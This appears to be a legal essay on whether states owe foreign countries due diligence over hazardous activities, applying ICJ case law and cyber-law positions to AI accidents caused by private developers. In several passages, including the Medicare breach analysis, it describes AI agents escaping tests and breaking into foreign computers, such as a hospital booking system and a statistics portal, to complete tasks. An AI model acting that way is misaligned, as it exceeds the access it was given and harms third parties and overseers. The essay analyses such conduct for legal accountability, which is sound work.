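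Lawyers have also cited the Trail Smelter case loosely. Van Dyke writes that the Joint Commission arbitrated the dispute and held Canada liable for more than $350,000. In fact, the commission only recommended a payment, which Canada then accepted by treaty. The mistake makes the precedent look stronger than it is, because most of the money came from a negotiated settlement rather than a judgment.

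Trimble's doubts about whether the rule existed were reasonable in 1986 but would be hard to defend now, because the rule no longer depends on Trail Smelter. Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University, interviewed for the same Los Angeles Times article as Trimble, relied on Corfu Channel for a duty to give other countries timely notice of a nuclear accident. Since then, states have restated the wider rule in treaties and declarations, and the International Court of Justice has endorsed it, first in 1996 and later in disputes between states, such as Pulp Mills.

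His point about practice has held up better. A government gives up nothing by agreeing to a preamble, and most of the later texts concern what states must prevent rather than what they must pay. A recipient state can now be confident that a frontier state owes it some care, at least where an AI accident damages the environment. But these precedents give it much less reason to expect compensation, or even a hearing, unless the frontier state has agreed to one.

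## What must a state do to meet its duty of prevention?

Governments have argued about how much care due diligence requires since at least the Alabama case. Britain said due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to the danger and to the strength of the state concerned. The tribunal leaned towards the American definition, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they are too weak. That objection counts against the argument, suggested by the Swiss shooting-range case, that a state owes foreigners only the protection it gives its own people.

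The Commission expects a state to take the care that "a good Government" would, meaning one with a working legal system and enough resources to monitor hazardous activities. It expects more of rich states than of poor ones, but it expects every state to do some monitoring. The care required also changes over time, because a precaution considered reasonable today may not be considered reasonable in ten years.

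After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged to Germany that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

### From licence to emergency

The Commission's 19 articles set out what a careful state does, roughly in the order it would do it. One of the Commission's examples is a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Suppose a company wants to build a reservoir a few kilometres upstream of a border.

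The articles apply if the activity is lawful, takes place in the state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and carries a risk of significant transboundary harm through its physical consequences. The Commission considered listing hazardous activities but decided against it, because new technology would soon have made the list out of date and because the risk usually depends on how and where the activity is carried out.

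**Risk** combines the probability of an accident with the size of the harm. It includes a high probability of significant harm, as when the reservoir is likely to seep into the neighbour's fields every winter, and a low probability of disastrous harm, such as a small chance that the dam will collapse above a town. It does not include a very low probability of harm that would be significant but not disastrous.

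Whether an activity involves risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known about its dangers. A state therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its ministry underestimated the danger. But if no informed observer could have seen the danger, the activity involved no risk in the legal sense, even if it later causes harm.

The state must require **prior authorisation**, in effect a licence, for the reservoir and for any major change to it. Existing reservoirs need one too, although their owners may get time to comply. If the company breaks the terms, the state must act, and if necessary withdraw the licence. Where a private company is in charge, the Commission limits the state's obligation to setting up suitable regulation and applying it, so the state does not have to run the dam or supervise every shift.

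Before granting the licence, the state needs a **risk assessment** that covers people, property and the environment in other countries. The company may carry out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for the conclusions.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must then **notify** its neighbour. It sends the assessment and the supporting technical information, and waits up to six months for a reply before deciding on the licence. It may withhold trade secrets and information vital to national security, but must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the possible harm.

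A neighbour that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can document them and ask the state of origin to reconsider. If the state of origin still sees no need to notify, the neighbour can insist on talks. During the talks, the state of origin must, if asked, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the work for a reasonable period.

In **consultations**, the two states look for precautions that strike a fair balance between their interests. The Commission lists factors to consider, without ranking them:

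- how great the risk is, and whether the states could prevent or repair the harm, including harm to the environment;
- how much the activity matters to the state of origin, compared with the possible harm next door;
- how much each state would contribute to the cost of prevention;
- whether the activity would still be viable with that cost, or could happen elsewhere or in another way;
- what standards the neighbour applies to similar activities of its own, and what standards other countries apply.

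If the downstream state offered to help pay for a stronger spillway, for example, it could reasonably expect the upstream state to build one. It would find this harder to demand if its own dams were worse. The downstream state has no veto, so if the talks fail, the upstream state may license the reservoir, as long as it takes its neighbour's interests into account.

The obligations continue once the reservoir is full. The two states exchange information about it, and the duties to plan for emergencies and to warn of them immediately apply throughout. The plans should include early warning systems.

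Under the articles, states that cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute must, if one of them asks, set up an impartial fact-finding commission. They must consider its report in good faith but need not accept it. Because the articles are not a treaty, a downstream state can insist on this procedure, including the six-month wait, only if an agreement with its neighbour or a rule of customary law requires it.

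### Two pulp mills on a shared river

Argentina and Uruguay had such an agreement. The River Uruguay forms part of their border, and a 1975 treaty required each state to inform a joint river commission of any planned works that might affect the water. The commission then had 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage. If it thought so, or could not decide, the other state had to be notified and had 180 days to respond. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) was about two mills that a Spanish company and a Finnish company planned to build on the Uruguayan bank.

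The river commission first asked Uruguay about the Spanish mill in October 2002. Uruguay sent the commission only a public summary of the environmental assessment before authorising the mill in October 2003. Argentina received the assessment within the following month. Uruguay authorised the Finnish mill in February 2005 and began sending Argentina the file that August.

Uruguay argued that the companies had told the river commission about their plans before it issued the authorisations. The Court held that information from a company cannot replace information from the state, because the treaty required the state to provide it. Uruguay also argued that it had followed its own legislation, but complying with domestic law does not excuse breaching a treaty. The Court found that Uruguay had also breached its obligations by approving preliminary construction work while the two governments were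 still negotiating.

Argentina lost on the pollution itself. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) reports that the Finnish mill, one of the largest in the world, had been running since November 2007. Argentina blamed it for a bloom of algae in February 2009, among other things, and argued that the treaty obliged Uruguay to achieve a result, namely a river free of harmful pollution. The Court held instead that Uruguay owed due diligence, which meant adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with "a certain level of vigilance", and monitoring both public and private operators. The evidence did not show that the mill had exceeded its discharge limits or that Uruguay had failed in this duty. The judges accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to the treaty, but held that it did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay.

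The judgment's most important contribution to general law concerns **environmental impact assessment**, a study of a project's likely effects. The Court said that states had accepted this practice so widely that general international law may now require it where a proposed industrial activity could do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the project, and monitoring must continue throughout the project's life where necessary. But each state decides what the assessment must contain, so it could require little.

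Uruguay had therefore broken its obligations to inform, notify and negotiate, but not its obligation to prevent pollution. The Court refused Argentina's request to have the Finnish mill dismantled, and the only remedy was its finding that Uruguay had acted wrongfully. *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, a commentary on the case, calls the distinction between procedural and substantive obligations artificial and says it ruled out any compensation beyond that finding. The criticism is only partly fair, because Argentina had not proved any pollution damage and the judges would have had little to compensate even without the distinction. But the outcome does mean that a state can skip notification with little consequence. Uruguay kept a working mill, and Argentina never got the chance to influence the plans before Uruguay approved them.

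The strict timetable also came from the 1975 treaty, and most neighbouring states have no similar agreement. McIntyre still argues in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the ruling matters beyond that treaty, because the Court linked notification of new projects to the customary duty of due diligence. The Court's next major case on the subject supports his view.

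### A road beside the San Juan

In December 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border. Costa Rica complained about Nicaragua's dredging of the river, and Nicaragua complained about a long road that Costa Rica had built beside it.

The judges extended the requirement of an impact assessment from industrial projects to any proposed activity that may cause significant harm across a border. They also held that a state must first check whether its project poses such a risk. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If that confirms the risk, the state must notify its neighbour and consult it in good faith where this is necessary to decide on precautions.

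Nicaragua did not owe Costa Rica a full assessment of its dredging, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm. (The Court separately found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels on Costa Rican territory.) Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, because of its size and its closeness to the river, and Costa Rica had not assessed that risk before starting work. The Court rejected Costa Rica's argument that there was an emergency. However, Nicaragua could not prove that sediment from the road had done significant harm, and like Argentina, it received only a declaration that its neighbour had broken the law.

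### What the climate opinion added

In both river cases the judges could identify the project and the two states concerned. Climate change has no single source, and every state contributes to it. In March 2023, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law obliges states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. The Court's answer of 23 July 2025 appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

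The Court held that the duty of prevention applies even when harm results from the combined acts of many states and companies and each state's share is hard to determine. It rejected some participants' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another. The Court did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law, but its opinion gives the fullest account so far of what due diligence involves.

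The more likely and the more serious the harm, the more a state must do to prevent it. A state must also consider how its activities add to those of others and what risks they may pose in the long term.

**Available science** also affects the standard, which is more demanding when there is strong evidence that significant harm is highly probable. New knowledge can raise it further. States must actively seek the information they need, so a government cannot use its failure to look as a defense. The Court expects states to use suitable technology to reduce a risk where it is readily available, although cost may affect what is reasonable.

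**International standards** help show what counts as reasonable care, even when they are not binding. The climate opinion includes recommended technical norms and some decisions of treaty conferences among these standards, so a court may judge a government's conduct by a voluntary standard that the government ignored.

The duty's requirements depend on **state capacity**. Rich countries must do more, and the requirements rise as a country develops. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to take precautions. But limited means do not excuse undue delay or remove the duty altogether.

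**Precaution** means acting before the science is certain. The Court adopted the view of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This helps a worried neighbour before an accident, but afterwards the neighbour may still struggle, as Argentina did in Pulp Mills, to prove that the state's conduct fell short.

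The last factor is **vigilance over private operators**. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and it must make the system work in practice. The Court said much the same in 2010. In its climate opinion, the Court applied this requirement to emissions and added that climate change calls for heightened vigilance.

The Court described the standard of due diligence for climate change as "stringent" because it considered the risk "indisputably established" by decades of international scientific reports and saw a danger to every state. A government whose experts disagree about a hazard could argue that the general factors apply but the stringent standard does not. However, it could not rely on its own opinion alone, because the Court wants an objective judgment of whether a risk exists and whether the state has done enough.

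### When the dam bursts anyway

Suppose the dam collapses because of a flaw in the rock that no survey could have found, and it floods a town across the border. If the state took due care, it has broken no duty, as with the factory filter that failed despite proper inspection. Under the Commission's scheme, the state of origin generally does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, so the town bears the loss unless someone else pays.

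The result can be the same even if everyone knew about the danger. Engineers might have put the chance of a collapse at one in ten thousand, and the two governments might have agreed on every reasonable precaution. If the collapse happens, the state will still have acted carefully. A court can also expect less of a poor upstream state, which weakens the town's claim even though the flood is just as deep.

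In the climate proceedings, some participants asked the Court to set out the consequences of lawful acts that cause significant damage. The Court declined because it read the General Assembly's question as covering only breaches. It also observed that the "polluter pays" principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it.

The flooded town could try suing the company. Under the Commission's articles, a state must not discriminate against foreign victims in access to its courts because of their nationality, their residence or where the injury happened. This gives them the same access as local victims, but no more. If that state's law makes victims prove negligence, the townspeople must prove it too, and no victim gets paid if the company has gone bankrupt.

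### A checklist for any hazardous activity

The following questions restate the duty for any hazardous activity, such as operating a reservoir or a pulp mill. The Court's decisions support most of them, at least for harm to the environment. The questions about licensing and contingency planning are based more on the Commission's articles. A state that can answer yes to every question that applies has very probably met its duty, even if harm follows.

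1. Does the state look for activities under its jurisdiction or control that could cause significant harm in other countries, and does it keep looking as technology and science change?
2. Does it consider probability and severity together, so that a small chance of disaster counts?
3. Does it require a licence before the activity starts, before any major change, and for activities that already exist?
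4. Did it have the possible harm abroad assessed before granting the licence, using the best available science?
5. Did the government itself, and not just the company, notify the states at risk in time for them to influence the decision?
6. Did it consult them in good faith and take their interests into account?
7. Are its precautions as strict as the danger, its own resources and current international standards call for?
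8. Does it act on plausible warnings without waiting for proof?
9. Does it monitor public and private operators for as long as the activity lasts, and enforce the rules when they break them?
10. Does it have an emergency plan, and does it warn other states as soon as it learns that something has gone wrong?

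## Does the duty cover AI built by private companies?

Private companies build most frontier AI, so a state harmed by an AI accident can blame the company's home state in one of two ways. It can argue that the AI's conduct counts as the home state's own, or that the home state should have regulated the company better. The first argument nearly always fails when a private laboratory built the AI. The second depends on whether states owe foreigners a duty to regulate software at all, which governments dispute.

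### Whose conduct is it?

Imagine that during a test, an AI agent breaks into the booking system of a hospital in another country and cancels a week of surgeries. Whether this counts as a state's conduct depends on who was running the test.

A private laboratory's conduct does not count as the state's unless an exception applies. The International Law Commission (2007) explains the exceptions in its commentary on the articles on state responsibility. One covers delegated public authority. If a law lets a company decide visa applications, for example, those decisions count as the state's. But a company that tests its own AI model is not exercising public authority when it does so, even if it also works for the visa office.

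Another exception covers conduct under the state's **direction or control**. It applies only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the harmful conduct was an integral part of it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but not for everything the contras did, although they depended heavily on American money. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", but the International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, about which rules of war applied. Subsidising a laboratory's chips or giving it large contracts would therefore not be enough to make a government responsible for the laboratory's accident under this exception.

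State responsibility is harder to determine when a contractor exceeds a lawful job. Suppose a ministry hires the laboratory to test the ministry's own network, and the agent goes on to break into the hospital's. The Commission would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions does not bear the risk that somebody will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct counts as its own even if the contractor ignored particular instructions.

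A state can also **adopt** private conduct afterwards. The International Court of Justice treated the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran as the militants' private act at first, and as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it. A government might adopt the hospital break-in by defending it and keeping the copied records, but not by apologising for it.

A state-run laboratory that belongs to a ministry is an organ of the state. Anything its staff do in their official capacity is the state's act, however junior they are and even if the work is commercial. But international law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not the state's act, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to order the seizure. A government could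 therefore buy a frontier AI developer outright without automatically being responsible for its accidents.

If the armed forces deployed the agent, there is little doubt that its actions are attributable to the state, because a state answers for the conduct of its forces even when they disobey orders. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, applied this rule to AI in a March 2026 blog post. He argues that a state that chooses to deploy AI for cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. On that view, a defence ministry could not excuse itself by showing that the agent had ignored its instructions.

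Attribution establishes only whose conduct it was, and the conduct must also break a rule. In her post for EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI model that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She asks whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent or some other state of mind. (She assumes that the obligation exists, which Britain, among others, disputes.)

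Van Benthem takes the elements of a sovereignty violation from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by an international group of experts on cyber operations and international law. A state can violate another state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over its inherently governmental functions. Neither requires intent on its face, though that does not settle whether intent is needed. Marques addresses the related question of when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, and favours objective tests. He notes that courts already consider an operation's scale and effects, and that with an opaque AI system there may be no human intention to find.

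In armed conflict, states must also ensure respect for the laws of war. Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) treats this as a duty of due diligence that applies throughout a military AI system's life but covers only foreseeable violations.

These rules make a government more answerable for AI it runs itself than for identical AI run by private companies. But states can agree otherwise, and the International Law Commission notes that a specific undertaking or guarantee can make a state responsible for conduct that the ordinary rules do not cover. A frontier state could therefore promise to answer for its private developers as if they were government laboratories.

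### When a government fails to act

A state can be at fault for how it handles private conduct, even when it isn't responsible for the conduct itself. In 1923, unknown attackers in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the League of Nations said that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. The International Law Commission similarly explains the Tehran case by saying that a state is responsible for failing to protect an embassy or regain control of it, even though it isn't responsible for the acts of the private individuals who seize it.

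The failure can lie with any public body. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, the International Court of Justice held that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the international commitments of the United States. So the United States could not defend itself after an AI accident by saying that California was responsible for AI safety.

It may be unclear which country should have acted, for example when a Californian developer runs its agent in a data centre in Iceland. The International Law Commission gives priority to the state in whose territory the activity takes place, but where several states have jurisdiction, it expects each of them to comply. Both governments could therefore have a duty to take precautions, the American one over the developer and the Icelandic one over the data centre.

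But an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. The duty is clear for a smelter or a pulp mill, and much less clear for software.

### From fumes to files

The no-harm rule grew out of disputes about air and water, and the International Court of Justice has confirmed it for the environment. The International Law Commission's prevention articles also protect people and property, but they cover only harm caused through physical consequences, a limit the Commission reads narrowly. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In the Commission's example of storing weapons, an accidental explosion counts as a consequence of the storage because the explosives are dangerous in themselves, but the weapons' possible later use in a war does not.

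A laboratory that keeps a model capable of breaking into computers is somewhat like the weapons store, because the danger comes from what is inside. But the model is dangerous because of its skill, which is not a physical quality in the ordinary sense. A victim's lawyer could reply that all computing is physical, since an intruder changes the electrical state of a machine abroad. But that argument would also cover a central bank's transfers, and the Commission added the physical requirement partly to exclude monetary policy.

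It makes more sense to look at the harm. If the agent stops a hospital's ventilators, patients suffer physically. If it deletes the hospital's records, patients may suffer later and less directly. If it only copies files, no one is physically harmed. Costa Rica is one of the few governments that would cover all three cases, provided the harm was significant. It said in 2023 that the duty to prevent transboundary harm extends to non-physical harm done through computers, according to *Due diligence*, part of an online guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE).

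### The dispute over cyberspace

A victim of a purely digital accident would have to rely mainly on the Corfu Channel principle, under which a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Governments have argued for about a decade over whether this principle binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by computer, but listed this among voluntary norms. The Tallinn Manual nevertheless treats the duty as binding.

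More than 25 states had also called the duty binding by 2023, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), a paper that draws on a roundtable at the London think tank Chatham House. The African Union, which has 55 member states, took the same view in January 2024. But supporters disagree about what the duty requires, and the sceptics include the most important frontier state. Below are some of the positions CCDCOE has collected.

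| State | Is the duty binding? | What the government expects |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Yes | Action if the state knew or should have known, plus reasonable vigilance over networks |
| Norway | Yes | Action if the state knew or should have known of an operation with serious consequences |
| Japan | Yes | At least, action after a credible warning about a group that the state supports |
| Australia | Probably, though it writes "should" | Reasonable steps if the state is aware of a wrongful act and able to end it |
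| Canada | Still studying the question | Feasible steps once the state knows of significant harm |
| New Zealand | Not convinced | If binding, action only on actual knowledge |
| United Kingdom | Not yet | Practicable steps, as a voluntary norm |
| United States | No | Reasonable steps after notification |

Supporters argue that Corfu Channel stated a general rule, and that general rules apply to new technology unless states agree otherwise. Sceptics reply that no such general rule exists, so supporters have to show that states follow one in cyberspace and accept it as law. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* gives several reasons for doubt. Albania had conceded the principle in Corfu Channel, so nobody argued the point. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to stop others from breaking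 international law. Among the governments that call the cyber duty binding, only Costa Rica and Norway rely on the law of transboundary harm.

Israel's government adds that a state can oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because the most capable systems are developed by a few companies with known addresses and enormous data centres, which a regulator can find about as easily as a power plant. It applies more strongly to models that anyone can download and run.

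National interests probably explain part of the disagreement. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a similar trade-off over sovereignty in cyberspace. A strict rule protects a state against foreign intrusions but leaves it less freedom to carry out its own. A government with a large cyber command or large AI companies has similar reasons to keep due diligence voluntary, but may want the duty when it is the victim. After the criminal group DarkSide attacked an American fuel pipeline in May 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind it, but that the Russian authorities had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the group was based in Russia.

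The United States' formal position is that there is no general obligation of due diligence, but it believes that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. This wording suits AI accidents because the harmful activity need not be malicious.

A recipient state can expect wide agreement that a frontier state should try to stop a runaway agent once it learns of the agent, but much less agreement that the frontier state had to regulate the developer or inspect its laboratory beforehand. The Tallinn experts rejected a duty to prevent cyber operations, and even Norway sees no legal basis for a general one. Ireland accepts a preventive element, but only where a state knows of an identifiable risk.

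### Arguments about AI in particular

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, go further and argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty about an irreversible danger does not excuse inaction. The right to life then requires governments to act. On this argument, the duty applies once the risk is real enough that states cannot dismiss it, even if nobody has shown that extinction is likely.

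The claim about precaution can be challenged. The three professors acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, and it did not help Argentina in Pulp Mills. The climate opinion supports them better, because it treated precaution as part of due diligence. But their conclusion is about extinction, and a break-in at a statistics portal is far less serious. A victim of a smaller accident could benefit only indirectly, in that a law requiring laboratories to contain dangerous models might well have led them to contain the Medicare agent too.

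The Partnership on AI is concerned with more ordinary accidents. Its post for Just Security extends the duty of care to harm that agents do to companies and individuals abroad, as well as to governments. It also says that the United Nations' voluntary cyber norms apply to agents that act online. It recommends measures such as testing before and after release, systems that detect failures, and limits on what an agent can do. The dispute over cyberspace justifies caution about whether international law imposes the duty at all.

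Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology leaders' own warnings about it. Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department. Beatrice Walton had argued years earlier that states must prevent and redress significant transboundary harm in cyberspace. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* does not regard that duty as established.

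### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would enter the Medicare portal on 18 June, even though it was obvious that AI would sometimes go wrong. States would almost never be at fault if the law required them to foresee the exact date and target, but they almost always would be if a vague expectation of trouble were enough.

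A sensible test of foreseeability lies somewhere in between. A zoo can foresee that a tiger will escape if a keeper leaves its gate open, even if it cannot predict the day. Marques similarly proposes that when a state deploys AI, harm from predictable system behaviour should count as foreseeable if the state did not test or supervise the system adequately. He applies the same rule to known ways of manipulating a model, such as corrupting its training data, and would excuse only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation. His historical example is Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly built to attack particular industrial equipment but spread well beyond it.

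Marques is writing about a state's own cyber operations, but a regulator could use the same test. It would have to know that agents with internet access and a difficult task sometimes break into other computers to finish it, but it would not have to predict what an agent will do next. Under the International Law Commission's informed-observer test, too, a developer's surprise is evidence, but not proof, that the harm was unforeseeable.

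The duty of prevention depends on whether the government should have expected agents to escape from tests, while the Corfu Channel principle depends on whether it knew, or in many governments' view should have known, that an agent in its territory was breaking into somebody's computers. A state could therefore be at fault even for an unpredictable break-in if officials heard about it while it was going on and did nothing. If officials heard nothing about such a break-in, the state would not be at fault, and the victim could recover compensation from the state only under some form of liability without breach.

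### The Medicare breach, step by step

If Australia brought a claim against the United States over the breach in June 2026, attribution would fail because OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that American officials directed its test or that the US government has adopted the break-in as its own. Australia would have to argue instead that the United States had failed to regulate OpenAI.

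Australia would then have to rely on the disputed cyber duty, because the agent did no environmental damage and reading files has no obvious physical consequences. Its own published position would make this harder. *Application of international law to cyberspace*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), calls for action from a state that is aware of an "internationally wrongful act" originating in its territory. A company cannot normally commit such an act, because international law generally binds states. Read literally, the Australian wording does not cover an accident at a private laboratory. The Dutch wording is better for this purpose because, according to CCDCOE, it covers any cyber activity that violates another state's rights, whoever carries it out.

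Australia would also struggle to prove knowledge. OpenAI did not discover the breach until August, and there is no public evidence that American officials knew before Australia did. The takeover of the German website was not yet public, and OpenAI employees had reportedly given their warnings to the company. To argue that Washington should have known in June, Australia would have to rely on general warnings about AI agents. By the time Australia could have notified Washington, the agent had finished, so Washington could not have stopped it.

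The United States could have required developers to isolate their tests from the live internet, monitor their agents and report escapes. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that some scholars consider laws requiring companies to report cyber incidents part of due diligence. A rich state could easily afford such rules. But Australia had no equivalent rules for AI developers in June, and the International Law Commission counts the affected state's own standards among the factors to consider. That makes it harder to call the American omission unreasonable.

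The harm was probably not significant either. The Tallinn Manual requires "serious adverse consequences", and Denmark's government excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The known harm was mostly lost staff time. The Czech government cites serious consequences for healthcare facilities as an example of harm that would count, but the Medicare portal published statistics, and there is no evidence that any patient lost care. An intrusion into a government server might violate sovereignty even without damage, but only if a state was responsible for the intrusion itself.

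Australia's claim would very probably fail, and the lack of significant harm could defeat it even if Australia won every other point.

### The same breach in December

Suppose that another American developer's test agent gets into the same portal in December 2026, reads similar files and does no more damage. Attribution would not change, because publicity does not make a company a state organ. The dispute over the cyber duty would also remain. A few months of incidents do not create customary international law, though governments' responses to them may eventually help create it.

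The facts about knowledge would be very different. Because of disclosures since July, a properly informed observer now knows that agents under test sometimes escape and that their developers may not notice for weeks. The International Law Commission anticipated that new knowledge could reveal a weakness in an activity that seemed safe when it began, and so bring it within the prevention articles.

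American lawyers could still argue that hearing about one agent in September did not mean the government knew about another in December. Australia could weaken this argument by formally writing to the US government beforehand to describe the pattern and ask what it was doing about it. The letter would also make it easier for Australia to rely on the American view that a notified state must take reasonable steps.

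The assessment of **available measures** would also change. A court could compare American practice with OpenAI's new safeguards and the rules Australia announced in November. If the United States still did not require developers to isolate their tests or report escapes, it would have to explain why. It could argue that a few months is too short to pass a law, but a government can question and inspect companies more quickly.

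California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is evidence that an American authority was enforcing the law. That would help the United States defend itself, because California's conduct counts as its own. But California also alleges in the suit that the attack was foreseeable, which would help a state bringing a claim against the United States.

The harm would be no more significant than in June. Repetition makes another breach more likely but not more damaging, and a high probability of minor harm is not a risk of significant harm. Even if Australia added the breaches together, as the International Court of Justice did with greenhouse gas emissions, the total harm would still be mostly staff time.

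Australia could therefore make a much stronger case in December that the United States was at fault, but it would still have suffered little harm. If the agent had instead stopped Medicare from paying doctors for a week, the harm would have been significant on almost any definition. The United States could no longer say that nobody had foreseen such an accident, and its best remaining defence would be that the no-harm rule does not cover digital accidents.

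## Does exposure to risk alone give a state a claim?

Australia's hypothetical claim over a second Medicare breach would fail largely because the breach did so little damage. A government may worry more about an accident that has not happened but would be enormous, and want the frontier state to take precautions now. Its claim depends on whether a state breaks the duty of prevention as soon as it takes too little care or only once harm occurs.

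### The older view

In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice (2010) found by 13 votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, such as the duty to notify Argentina. It also found, by 11 votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligation to prevent harm.

In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the "core question" about Costa Rica's road was whether it had significantly harmed Nicaragua. Soil from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the sediment in the river, and the few measurements available showed no significant effect. The Court dismissed the substantive claim because Nicaragua had not proved harm. Unlike in the mill case, where it had examined Uruguay's regulation, the Court did not ask how carefully Costa Rica had built the road.

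Nicaragua also complained that harm might happen later, for example if a lorry spilled toxic chemicals into the river. Costa Rica answered that its regulations kept dangerous cargo off that road. The judges called the complaint "speculative" and added that it failed to show any harm, though harm is hard to show before a spill has happened. They also refused to order Costa Rica to assess future projects near the border, because they saw no reason to think it would break the law.

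This approach had some support in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The Court relied on that rule in the 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, and held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if somebody commits genocide.

Some judges in the 2015 case disagreed with the majority's reasoning. The *Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015) argues that a state that plans a project carelessly can be responsible "even in the absence of material damage". She mainly had in mind projects that a state carries out itself, and she expressly set aside ultrahazardous activities, so her opinion does not settle what a state owes its neighbours over a private AI laboratory.

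Judge John Dugard worried that a state could skip its assessment and later argue that, since nothing had gone wrong, it had never owed a duty of care. In *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, the Toronto law professor Brunnée describes both opinions and adds that environmental lawyers had commonly thought a procedural failure breached the duty of prevention even if no harm followed.

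### What the Court said in 2025

Three passages in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) support the dissatisfied judges.

- **Paragraph 427.** A state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate from emissions may be a wrongful act. The wrong lies in breaching the obligation, and not in the emissions themselves.
- **Paragraph 433.** State responsibility requires a wrongful act that is attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". A claimant has to prove causation only to obtain reparation.
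- **Paragraph 445.** The obligations to stop a breach and not to repeat it "apply irrespective of the existence of harm".

Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, concludes that a state must prove harm to obtain compensation, but not to obtain a finding of breach, an end to the breach or a guarantee of non-repetition. For those, it need only show that the other state's precautions are inadequate for the risk. She thinks the Court meant to depart from the approach it took in 2010 and 2015.

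Brunnée also goes too far in writing that the Court "could not have been more explicit". She gets her clearest statement by joining half a sentence about the climate, from paragraph 427, to a phrase from paragraph 433 about state responsibility in general, where lawyers already accepted that some breaches cause no harm. Whether a particular breach requires harm depends on the obligation, as the genocide case shows. And in paragraph 429 the Court describes the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of an obligation.

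Her reading is still the better one. The Court also states that the duty of prevention applies where there is a risk of significant harm but no harm yet, and its examples of wrongful acts include failing to regulate emissions and failing to carry out impact assessments. If a government fails to license or inspect a factory, it makes little sense to wait for a leak before calling that a breach.

### Beyond the climate

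The opinion is advisory. The Court found that emissions are already causing significant harm, and the General Assembly had asked about states that "have caused significant harm". The judges could therefore say that a state can breach its obligations without causing harm, without having to apply this to a state that had caused none. Because of decades of agreed science, they also did not have to decide whether the risk was real.

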